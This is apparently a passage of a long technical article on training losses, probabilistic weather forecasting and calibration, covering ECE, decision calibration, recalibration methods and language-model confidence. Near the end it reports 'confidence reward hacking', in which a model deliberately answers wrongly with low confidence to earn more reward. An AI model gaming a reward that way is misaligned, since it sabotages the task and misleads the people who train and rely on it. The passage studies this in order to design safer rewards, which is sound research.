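Weather forecasting shows the effect of the loss on a much larger scale. Weather services traditionally solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Machine-learned models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reanalysis made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines old observations with a forecasting model to reconstruct the weather everywhere, including places without instruments. ERA5 has hourly values from January 1940 on a 0.25-degree grid, according to *Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025).

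Early studies of machine-learned weather forecasts were hard to compare because they used different data and metrics. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by turning part of ERA5 into a benchmark with simple shared metrics. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) updated it with metrics that follow the practice of leading weather centres.

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was one of the models that made machine learning weather forecasting well known. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on 39 years of ERA5 data to minimise squared error. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast had a lower root mean squared error than HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable,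 altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier at longer lead times, as should happen when a model is trained on squared error and the future is uncertain. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, bringing winds of 20 metres per second to that town and none to the other. A forecast that picks one town will be right half the time and off by 20 metres per second in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 metres per second in both towns describes weather that cannot happen, but its average squared error is only 100.

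Blurring could have given GraphCast an unfair advantage, because the physical equations behind HRES do not blur its forecasts. Lam and colleagues checked this by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised their error. GraphCast still outperformed HRES on 88.0% of the targets, so blurring does not explain most of its lead.

GraphCast was outperformed mostly in the stratosphere, where its training loss gave errors the least weight. When the two highest levels were excluded, it was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. The loss determined where the model was accurate as well as what kind of forecast it made.

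Blurring can matter a great deal for a wind farm. Models usually predict wind as an eastward and a northward component. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the mean of each component is zero, and so is the speed calculated from those means. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast considerably underestimated wind speeds.

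Even a correct mean wind speed would not give the correct mean power, because power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed over much of a turbine's working range. If the speed is equally likely to be 6 or 12 metres per second, the mean is 9, and 9³ is 729. But the mean of 6³ and 12³ is 972, so calculating power from the mean speed would understate the expected power by a quarter.

### Training on the whole distribution

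A grid operator who has the probability of each possible wind speed can work out the expected power, or the chance of producing too little. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the last term is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. At each value of *z*, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for predicting whether the outcome will be at most *z*. The CRPS adds up these scores over every *z*, so minimizing it trains a model to predict the whole distribution. When the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

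In the storm example, picking a town gives an average CRPS of 10, and so does predicting 10 metres per second in both towns. A forecast that gives each town a 50% chance of 20 metres per second and a 50% chance of calm scores 5.

Forecasters usually express a distribution as an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that each describe one way the weather could develop. The ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Without the subtraction, the expected score would be best if every member predicted the median.

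ECMWF tried both kinds of training on closely related models. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) builds on the centre's machine-learned model, AIFS, which was trained on squared error and whose forecasts lost fine detail at longer lead times. The new version was trained by generating ensembles of two or four members and scoring them with a form of the CRPS that corrects most of the bias of such small samples. Its forecasts kept a realistic amount of detail at all lead times. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, its scores were 5–20% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

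With the loss alone, smooth fields such as air pressure patterns slowly filled with spurious small ripples in the first tests, so the team also had to change how the model passed information from one step to the next. The new model was also worse in the stratosphere, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the low weight their loss gave to high altitudes.

A model can also learn the distribution without training on the CRPS. GenCast uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible weather state. Price and colleagues found that its individual forecasts were as sharp as ERA5, but its ensemble average was blurry, like GraphCast's forecasts. GenCast's CRPS was significantly better than that of ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

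Most of these scores judge each place separately, but a grid operator needs to know the total output of many places. Suppose two wind farms each have a 50% chance of producing 100 megawatts and a 50% chance of producing nothing. If both are always windy at the same time, the total will be either 0 or 200 megawatts. If one is windy exactly when the other is calm, the total will always be 100 megawatts. The forecast for each farm is the same in both cases, so a CRPS calculated farm by farm cannot distinguish between them.

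Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a model called FGN on this kind of location-by-location CRPS, and it still learned realistic patterns across places. Its CRPS was on average 6.5% better than GenCast's at single locations and 8.7% better for averages over regions. The researchers think FGN learned these patterns because all the randomness in a forecast comes from only 32 random numbers, which the model uses everywhere on the globe. With so few random numbers, the easiest way to predict each place well may be to learn how places vary together. The loss does not guarantee this, since a separate model for each location could have scored just as well at single locations without learning any of these patterns. By the time of their paper, at least four other weather models had used the CRPS or a variant of it in training.

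### What a wind-farm operator needs

Even with a better loss function, the results depend on which data are treated as the truth and how much weight each location gets. Researchers often average scores over the whole globe, which is mostly ocean. Suppose a new model reduces errors by 10% in 98% of locations but increases them by 20% in the 2% that have wind farms. If errors were initially the same size everywhere, the global score would improve by 9.4%.

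This example is invented, and the available evidence is more reassuring. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's advantage generally held across regions. Price and colleagues ran a simplified test at 5,344 wind farm locations, converting wind speeds into power with a standard curve and adding up the power within each region. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than the ECMWF ensemble's for the first two days, and it remained significantly better for ten days. But they used winds 10 metres above the ground, far below a large turbine's hub, and treated reconstructions of the weather as the true winds instead of using measurements at the farms. A later version of GenCast also predicts winds at 100 metres.

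Reconstructed wind speeds can differ greatly from the wind at a turbine. A grid cell in ERA5 is about 28 kilometres across at the equator, too coarse to show how a ridge or a neighbouring turbine slows the wind. *A Two-Step Spatio-Temporal Framework for Turbine-Height Wind Estimation at Unmonitored Sites* (2026) compared ERA5 with measurements at hub height on seven wind farms. The root mean squared error was 1.7 metres per second against each farm's average wind speed and 2.1 against its highest, which is closer to the wind before the turbines slow it. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Spatio-Temporal Models for Wind Speed Prediction* (2025), ERA5 underestimated the strongest 5% of observed winds by 1.3 metres per second on average, and the strongest 1% by 1.8. Such winds can damage turbines or force operators to shut them down.

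ERA5 has weaknesses for other users too. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their evaluation because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases, and GenCast's and FGN's main results also omit rainfall for similar reasons. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports that a model trained on ERA5 helped find an error in ERA5's near-ground temperatures.

Changing the data used to score predictions can reverse a comparison between models. Lang and colleagues trained their model at two resolutions. The finer version seemed worse at predicting wind and temperature about 1.5 kilometres up when judged against ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather, but it was much better when judged against observations.

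Freiesleben and Zezulka think WeatherBench represents global weather forecasting well, but that its default scores do not show which model an energy planner should use. Users can define their own metrics, such as one that penalises overestimates of sunshine more than underestimates, because planning for too much solar power may leave the grid short. A wind-farm operator could weight places by installed capacity. To close the remaining gap, someone would have to provide measurements from the turbines.

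### Default losses for language models

Language models usually start by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The loss is again cross-entropy, applied to the token that came next. Because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, it trains the model to predict the probability of each possible next token in the training text.

Suppose a sentence about a disease has two common endings, and 70% of the texts that contain it repeat a myth while 30% give the correct fact. The expected loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 70%. The correct ending may be far more common in passages that read like a medical textbook, and the model can learn that too. In every context, the model is trained to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

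Each prediction depends on all the earlier text, so the losses for the individual tokens add up to the log loss for the whole passage. This avoids the problem of the two wind farms, because the model has to learn how the parts of a text fit together. The loss still gives every token the same weight, so mispredicting a digit in a drug dose adds no more to it than mispredicting an equally unlikely comma, much as an error over an empty ocean can count as much as one over a wind farm.

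Developers then usually train on people's preferences. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r*. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model that learns to score answers from raters' choices between pairs can also be trained with log loss. The score of answer A minus the score of answer B is the predicted log odds that a rater prefers A. If 75% of raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when the difference is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the scores only rank answers against each other and don't show whether any of them is good. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the loss is lowest when the wrong answer has the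 higher score.

The formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, short answers get the higher score. Training the language model to earn high scores then pushes it towards short answers for everybody. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model from its earlier behaviour, but the model's probabilities no longer have to match how often people write each continuation, which can harm its calibration.

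### Why the defaults persist

Some of the reasons are practical. Training makes many small changes to a model, each in the direction that reduces the loss, so the loss has to respond to small changes. Accuracy does not respond when, for example, the predicted risk for a sick patient rises from 3% to 4%, because the patient is still below the hospital's threshold and the decision is still wrong.

Training on log loss also corrects confident mistakes much faster than training on the Brier score. Many models calculate a score on the log-odds scale and convert it to a probability. From a formula that Sharma gives for proper losses, the slope of log loss with respect to this score is *q* − *y*, and the slope of the Brier score is 2(*q* − *y*)*q*(1 − *q*). If a sick patient (*y* = 1) gets a prediction of 0.1% (*q* = 0.001), the slope is −0.999 for log loss and −0.002 for the Brier score, so training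 on the Brier score will barely change the prediction. The drawback of log loss is that its slope is just as steep when the model was right and the label was wrong.

Teams also use standard losses because shared metrics let researchers compare methods, as WeatherBench did for forecasts. A team that expects others to judge its model by root mean squared error will naturally train on squared error. Software libraries also provide the standard losses with settings that usually work, while anyone designing a better loss would have to decide which thresholds or places matter and defend that choice.

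Model developers often should not have to decide during training how bad each kind of error is. A weather service does not know every farmer, airline and grid operator who will use its forecast, and errors cost them different amounts. With a strictly proper loss and a good enough model, the service can publish probabilities and let each user choose a threshold. Two hospitals that share a model but disagree about how bad a missed case is can do the same. Training the model to reflect one hospital's judgment could make the predictions worse for the other.

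Log loss is a sensible default for the screening model because it puts a high weight on thresholds near 5%. If the predictions near 5% are wrong, the hospital should check whether the model is too simple, as in the blood marker example, before it designs a new loss.

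## Calibration: what it guarantees and how it is measured

Log loss trains the hospital's model to predict each patient's true risk, but no real model fits every patient, so the hospital has to check the predictions. A single patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 20% was right, because the patient turns out to be either sick or healthy, and both are compatible with 20%. The hospital can only check whether about a fifth of all the patients who got that prediction are sick.

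Formally, a model *p* is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it predicts,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

where *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the same condition as a test. Suppose someone replaced each real diagnosis with the toss of a coin weighted by the model's prediction. If the model is perfectly calibrated, nobody who sees only the predictions and the outcomes can tell the tosses from the diagnoses. Two calibrated forecasters can still disagree about tomorrow, one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each of them groups the days differently.

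### Building and reading a reliability curve

To draw a reliability curve, the hospital groups its test patients by predicted risk. For each group it plots the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who were sick on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean the predictions were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

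Suppose the hospital's model gives only three different predictions:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Sick patients | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| 30% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the predictions are too extreme. The groups are large enough to rule out chance. This pattern is typical of overfitting, in which a model has learned noise in its training data.

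### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, splits into three parts. If *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *N* patients receive the prediction *p<sub>k</sub>*, a share *o<sub>k</sub>* of them are sick, and *ō* is the share of all patients who are sick, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

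The calibration term is the squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the model sorts patients into groups whose actual rates differ widely. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is, and for the hospital it is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every patient | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
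| The hospital's model | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0196 | 0.0183 |
| The same model with observed rates as predictions | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0196 | 0.0177 |

A model that predicts 2% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the patients are sick, but it is useless for deciding whom to call back. Every patient falls below the 5% threshold, so the doctors call back nobody and miss all 200 cases. With the miscalibrated model, they call back 500 patients and find 100 cases. A hospital that compared the two models on calibration alone would choose the first.

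The Brier scores differ by only 0.0013 because the disease is rare and the uncertainty term is much larger than the other terms. A Brier score therefore means little without the score of a constant prediction for comparison.

### Four levels of calibration

In practice nobody expects perfect calibration, and statisticians distinguish degrees of it. In 2016 Ben Van Calster and colleagues defined four levels. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in BMC Medicine, explains them for medical readers.

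| Level | What has to agree | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction and the overall rate | Passes, since both are 2% |
| Weak | The above, and predictions are on the whole neither too extreme nor too cautious | Fails |
| Moderate | Each predicted risk and the observed rate among patients who received it | Fails, for example with 30% against 20% |
| Strong | The predicted and observed risk for every combination of patient characteristics | Fails |

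A model that fails even at the first level can lead to overtreatment. An external study compared two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776, against 0.771 for QRISK2), so someone choosing by AUC would have picked it, but it overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

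Weak calibration comes down to two numbers. The statistician fits a line to the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=1)}{\Pr(y=0)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The slope *b* should be 1, and a smaller slope, such as the hospital model's value of about 0.73, means the predictions are too extreme. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* with the slope fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The hospital's model has an intercept of 0 because its errors cancel out.

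A model's calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal even when its intercept and slope are ideal, so checking moderate calibration requires plotting the curve, usually with a smoothing method. *Calibration* cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it, which the hospital's test set just meets. The article advises against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, partly because its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration.

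The article calls strong calibration "utopic". Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations, so with 10,000 patients the hospital would average about ten patients per combination, and most combinations would contain no sick patients. The hospital therefore could not check for strong calibration, let alone achieve it.

### Calibration within subgroups

Moderate calibration still allows large errors for recognisable groups of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients get a prediction of 4% and 40 of them are sick, as predicted. But 24 of the 200 patients with a family history of the disease are sick (12%), compared with 16 of the other 800 (2%). The hospital calls back none of the 1,000 patients, though it should have called back those with a family history.

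Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group *S* in a chosen collection:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\; x \in S\,] = v \quad \text{for every } S \text{ in the collection}$$

The groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to the groups for women, smokers and patients of clinic B. The requirement is ordinary calibration if the only group is the whole population, and strong calibration if there is a group for every combination of characteristics. The developer has to choose a set of groups between these extremes that the data can support.

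A richer collection of groups also makes the model more informative. A model that predicts 2% for everyone would not be multicalibrated if the collection included patients with a family history. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger result, that a model multicalibrated for a rich enough collection does at least about as well as the best rule in a benchmark class for many losses at once.

Calibration does not correct a poorly chosen target. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending and was about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients, but it still understated the needs of Black patients.

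### Expected calibration error and its faults

Machine learning papers usually summarise a reliability curve with a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into *M* bins, usually 10 to 15 of equal width.
2. Put each prediction into its bin.
3. For each bin, calculate the average prediction and the share of cases in which the event occurred.
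4. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\big|$$

With one bin for each of its three predictions, the hospital's model has an ECE of (8,000 × 0.0025 + 1,500 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.10)/10,000 = 0.01.

With a single bin, the same model would have an ECE of 0, because the average prediction and the overall rate are both 2%. With the usual ten bins, about 95% of the hospital's patients fall in the 0–10% bin, which covers both sides of the doctors' threshold, so errors at 4% and at 6% could cancel out unnoticed.

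Gopalan and Hu give an extreme example. Half the cases are always positive and half always negative, and a model predicts 0.5 for all of them, so its ECE is 0. If the model instead predicts 0.499 for the negative cases and 0.501 for the positive ones, the predictions have hardly changed, but the ECE without bins jumps to 0.499. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0 again. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is 0.499. One remedy is the smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly.

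Small samples make ECE too high. Suppose a bin holds 100 patients, each with a predicted and true risk of 20%. The share who are sick will differ from 20% by about 3 percentage points on average, through chance alone. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of about 0.03 with 100 patients in each such bin, and about 0.003 with 10,000. Using bins with equal numbers of cases makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

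With more than two classes, the standard version of ECE measures calibration only for the class the model ranks highest. For a model that classifies skin lesions, the top-ranked diagnosis could be correct as often as predicted, yet the probabilities for melanoma could be badly wrong whenever it ranks second.

Ferrer also objects that an ECE doesn't show how much a developer would gain by fixing the problem. She prefers calibration loss, the amount by which recalibrating the predictions using separate data improves a proper score such as the Brier score. For the hospital, this loss would be at most about 0.0006, or 3% of the Brier score. She thinks developers should use such measures to decide whether to add a recalibration step, and compare finished models by the proper score itself, which would have kept the constant 2% prediction from winning.

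### Measuring the harm to decisions

Calibration matters because it lets users act on a model's predictions as if they were the true probabilities. If the model is perfectly calibrated, no one who relies on its predictions alone can do better than this, however they weigh different kinds of error. Conversely, if every possible user does best by acting this way, the model is perfectly calibrated.

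The harm miscalibration does depends on where the errors fall relative to the thresholds people use to make decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecast. On half the days the forecast chance of rain is 40%, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. The ECE is 0.2, which is very high. Yet the miscalibration does no harm to a person who minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day exactly as much as getting wet. That person takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, and would make the same decisions if the forecasts were corrected to 20% and 80%.

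The same forecast might make someone else worse off. A person who dislikes rain more might have a threshold of 30%. They would carry an umbrella on every day with a 40% forecast, even though the true chance is 20% and they would rather leave it at home.

A small calibration error can also do more harm than a large one. Suppose the hospital had a different model that predicted 1% for 8,000 patients, correctly, and 4% for the other 2,000, of whom 6% were sick. Its ECE would be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, a fiftieth of the weather forecast's. The doctors would call back nobody. If the model had predicted the correct 6%, they would have called back the 2,000 patients and found 120 cases, with 1,880 needless follow-ups. At the doctors' ratio of 19 to 1, finding 120 cases justifies 2,280 needless follow-ups, so the error of two percentage points does as much harm as 400 needless follow-ups.

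Hu and Wu turn this reasoning into a measure. They take a user with a given set of payoffs and calculate how much better that user would have done with recalibrated predictions. The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such improvement for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CDL}(p) = \sup_{u}\Big(\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\sigma(p(x)),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(\sigma_u(p(x)),y)\big]\Big)$$

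Here *u* is the payoff, σ is any rule for turning predictions into actions, and σ<sub>u</sub> is the rule of a user who trusts the predictions. A low CDL guarantees that no user could gain much by replacing σ<sub>u</sub> with another rule, even if the developer never learns that user's payoff.

CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE, and two models with the same ECE can fall near opposite ends of that range. Suppose an event has a 55% chance every time and a model always predicts 50%. The ECE is 0.05 and the CDL is 0.10, because a user with a threshold just above 50% takes the wrong action every time. Now suppose predictions are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 and each is 5 points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the CDL is only about 0.0025. Whatever the user's threshold, only the few predictions just above it lead to a wrong action, and those cases are so close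 to the threshold that the wrong action loses the user little.

### Decision calibration with many classes

Full calibration becomes impractical when a model assigns probabilities to many classes. A model that gives the probabilities of seven skin diseases in steps of 10% has 8,008 possible predictions, and one that covers ten diseases has 92,378. A developer would need enough patients who received each prediction to check whether all its probabilities were right.

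Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this by asking only for what the users' decisions require. Their condition, decision calibration, applies to a chosen set of loss functions ℓ and the decision rules δ that go with them. For each pair, the loss that users would expect from the predictions must equal the loss they actually suffer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{y},\,\delta(p(x)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,\delta(p(x)))\big]$$

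where *ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the model's predicted probabilities and *y* is the real one. This gives users two guarantees. They cannot do better by borrowing the decision rule of another user in the set, and they can work out their average loss before any outcomes are known.

The hospital's three-group model shows why the second guarantee matters. At the 5% threshold, its errors change no decisions, so the doctors still make the right choices. But they would expect to find 150 cases and miss 50, when they actually find 100 and miss 100. They would expect total harm equivalent to 1,300 needless follow-ups, but the actual harm is equivalent to 2,300. A manager who relied on the model would hire enough staff to treat 150 patients, 50 more than the doctors find.

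Older forms of calibration are special cases. Calibration of only the top class, which the usual ECE measures, is enough for users who either name a class or answer "I don't know" and regard all wrong answers as equally bad. Doctors choosing between surgery, a biopsy and sending the patient home need more than that. Zhao and colleagues showed that, if users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their method improved decisions on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The guarantees hold on average over the population, not for each individual patient.

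They also assume that the loss is a simple average over the possible outcomes. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers users such as investors, who may fear one large loss more than many small ones. If describing such a user's loss function takes *m* features of the outcome, the number of cases needed even to check for decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of *m*. This growth disappears if users choose the better action with high probability instead of always, because a tiny change in a prediction then no longer flips their choice.

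### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Miscalibration is often cheap to repair, because the developer can leave the model alone and correct its output. The best-known method for yes-or-no predictions, Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Collect its predictions for labelled cases that it did not see in training.
3. Convert each prediction *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
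4. Find the numbers *a* and *b* that minimise log loss when *a* + *b* × (log odds) replaces the original log odds.
5. Convert the new log odds back to a probability, and test the result on a third set of cases.

For the hospital, *a* is about −0.68 and *b* about 0.73. The correction changes the three predictions from 0.25%, 2% and 30% to 0.6%, 2.8% and 21%, compared with observed rates of 0.5%, 4% and 20%. With only two parameters, the curve cannot bend enough to fix the middle group. The hospital could instead use histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed rate in its bin, but with few patients per bin this method would fit noise. Ferrer reports that simple corrections like Platt scaling usually do an excellent job and that more elaborate ones add little.

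Temperature scaling is simpler still, and common for models with many classes. Such a model produces a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The developer divides every score by one number *T*, the temperature, again chosen to minimise log loss on held-out cases:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. A temperature of 2 softens these to 63%, 23% and 14%. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Platt scaling with a positive *b* keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change either.

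Temperature scaling would work badly for the hospital. A temperature above 1 pulls yes-or-no predictions towards 50%, so a temperature of 1.5 would raise the already excessive 30% to 36%, and 0.25% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the model would predict about 145 cases among 8,000 patients, when there were only 40. A temperature below 1 would lower all three predictions, including the two that are already too low. Correcting predictions for a rare disease requires the extra number *a*.

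Some models need a thorough refit. *Calibration* describes a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks in Innsbruck were too high on average and too extreme. The Innsbruck dataset was large enough to re-estimate all the model's coefficients, which improved the calibration.

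### Neural networks and language models

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks could be highly accurate and still give poorly calibrated probabilities, and they proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. Work on the subject usually starts from their paper, but neural networks aren't always overconfident. Later researchers studied networks that are already calibrated when training ends, and language models are often calibrated before developers train them on human preferences.

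*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several ways a language model can express confidence: the probabilities it assigns to tokens, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers get low values unless the researcher adjusts for length. Chatbot users normally see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and hedging.

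Models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and training on human preferences make their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4 for this, and add that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. They checked the reports for nine recent families of models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no measure of calibration in any of them. They call this an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

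*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested 15 recent models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability of being right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives *A*(1 − *A*), the Brier score of someone with the same accuracy *A* who always stated *A* as their confidence.

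| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
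| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank calibration by the Brier score, but that score also rewards accuracy and resolution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 0.103, and Gemini gets there largely by being right more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was worth no more than a constant 69%, and Flash-Lite would have done much better by always stating 55%. The best models did have useful confidence, about as good as the volunteer's. Their small differences in ECE may be noise, since 200 questions spread over ten bins leave few in each. The questions were also chosen to provoke miscalibration, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary use.

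Smaller models do worse when asked for a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. Other work has found that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. These findings can both be true because the first concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration.

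A model's internal activity may therefore contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by estimating accuracy from that activity and then adjusting the activity until the stated confidence matches the estimate. Calibration error fell substantially in every model tested. The method requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models rarely have.

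### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train for calibration directly. Models that reason at length before answering usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtracted its Brier score from the reward:

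$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other proper scoring rules can fail here. If log loss replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero gets about 0. The model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs on practical datasets.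 They show that the Brier version is safe only if the penalty is weighted no more heavily than the reward for being correct. They also construct safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, which made many questions hard to answer. In the table, AUC measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

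| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE | Average ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

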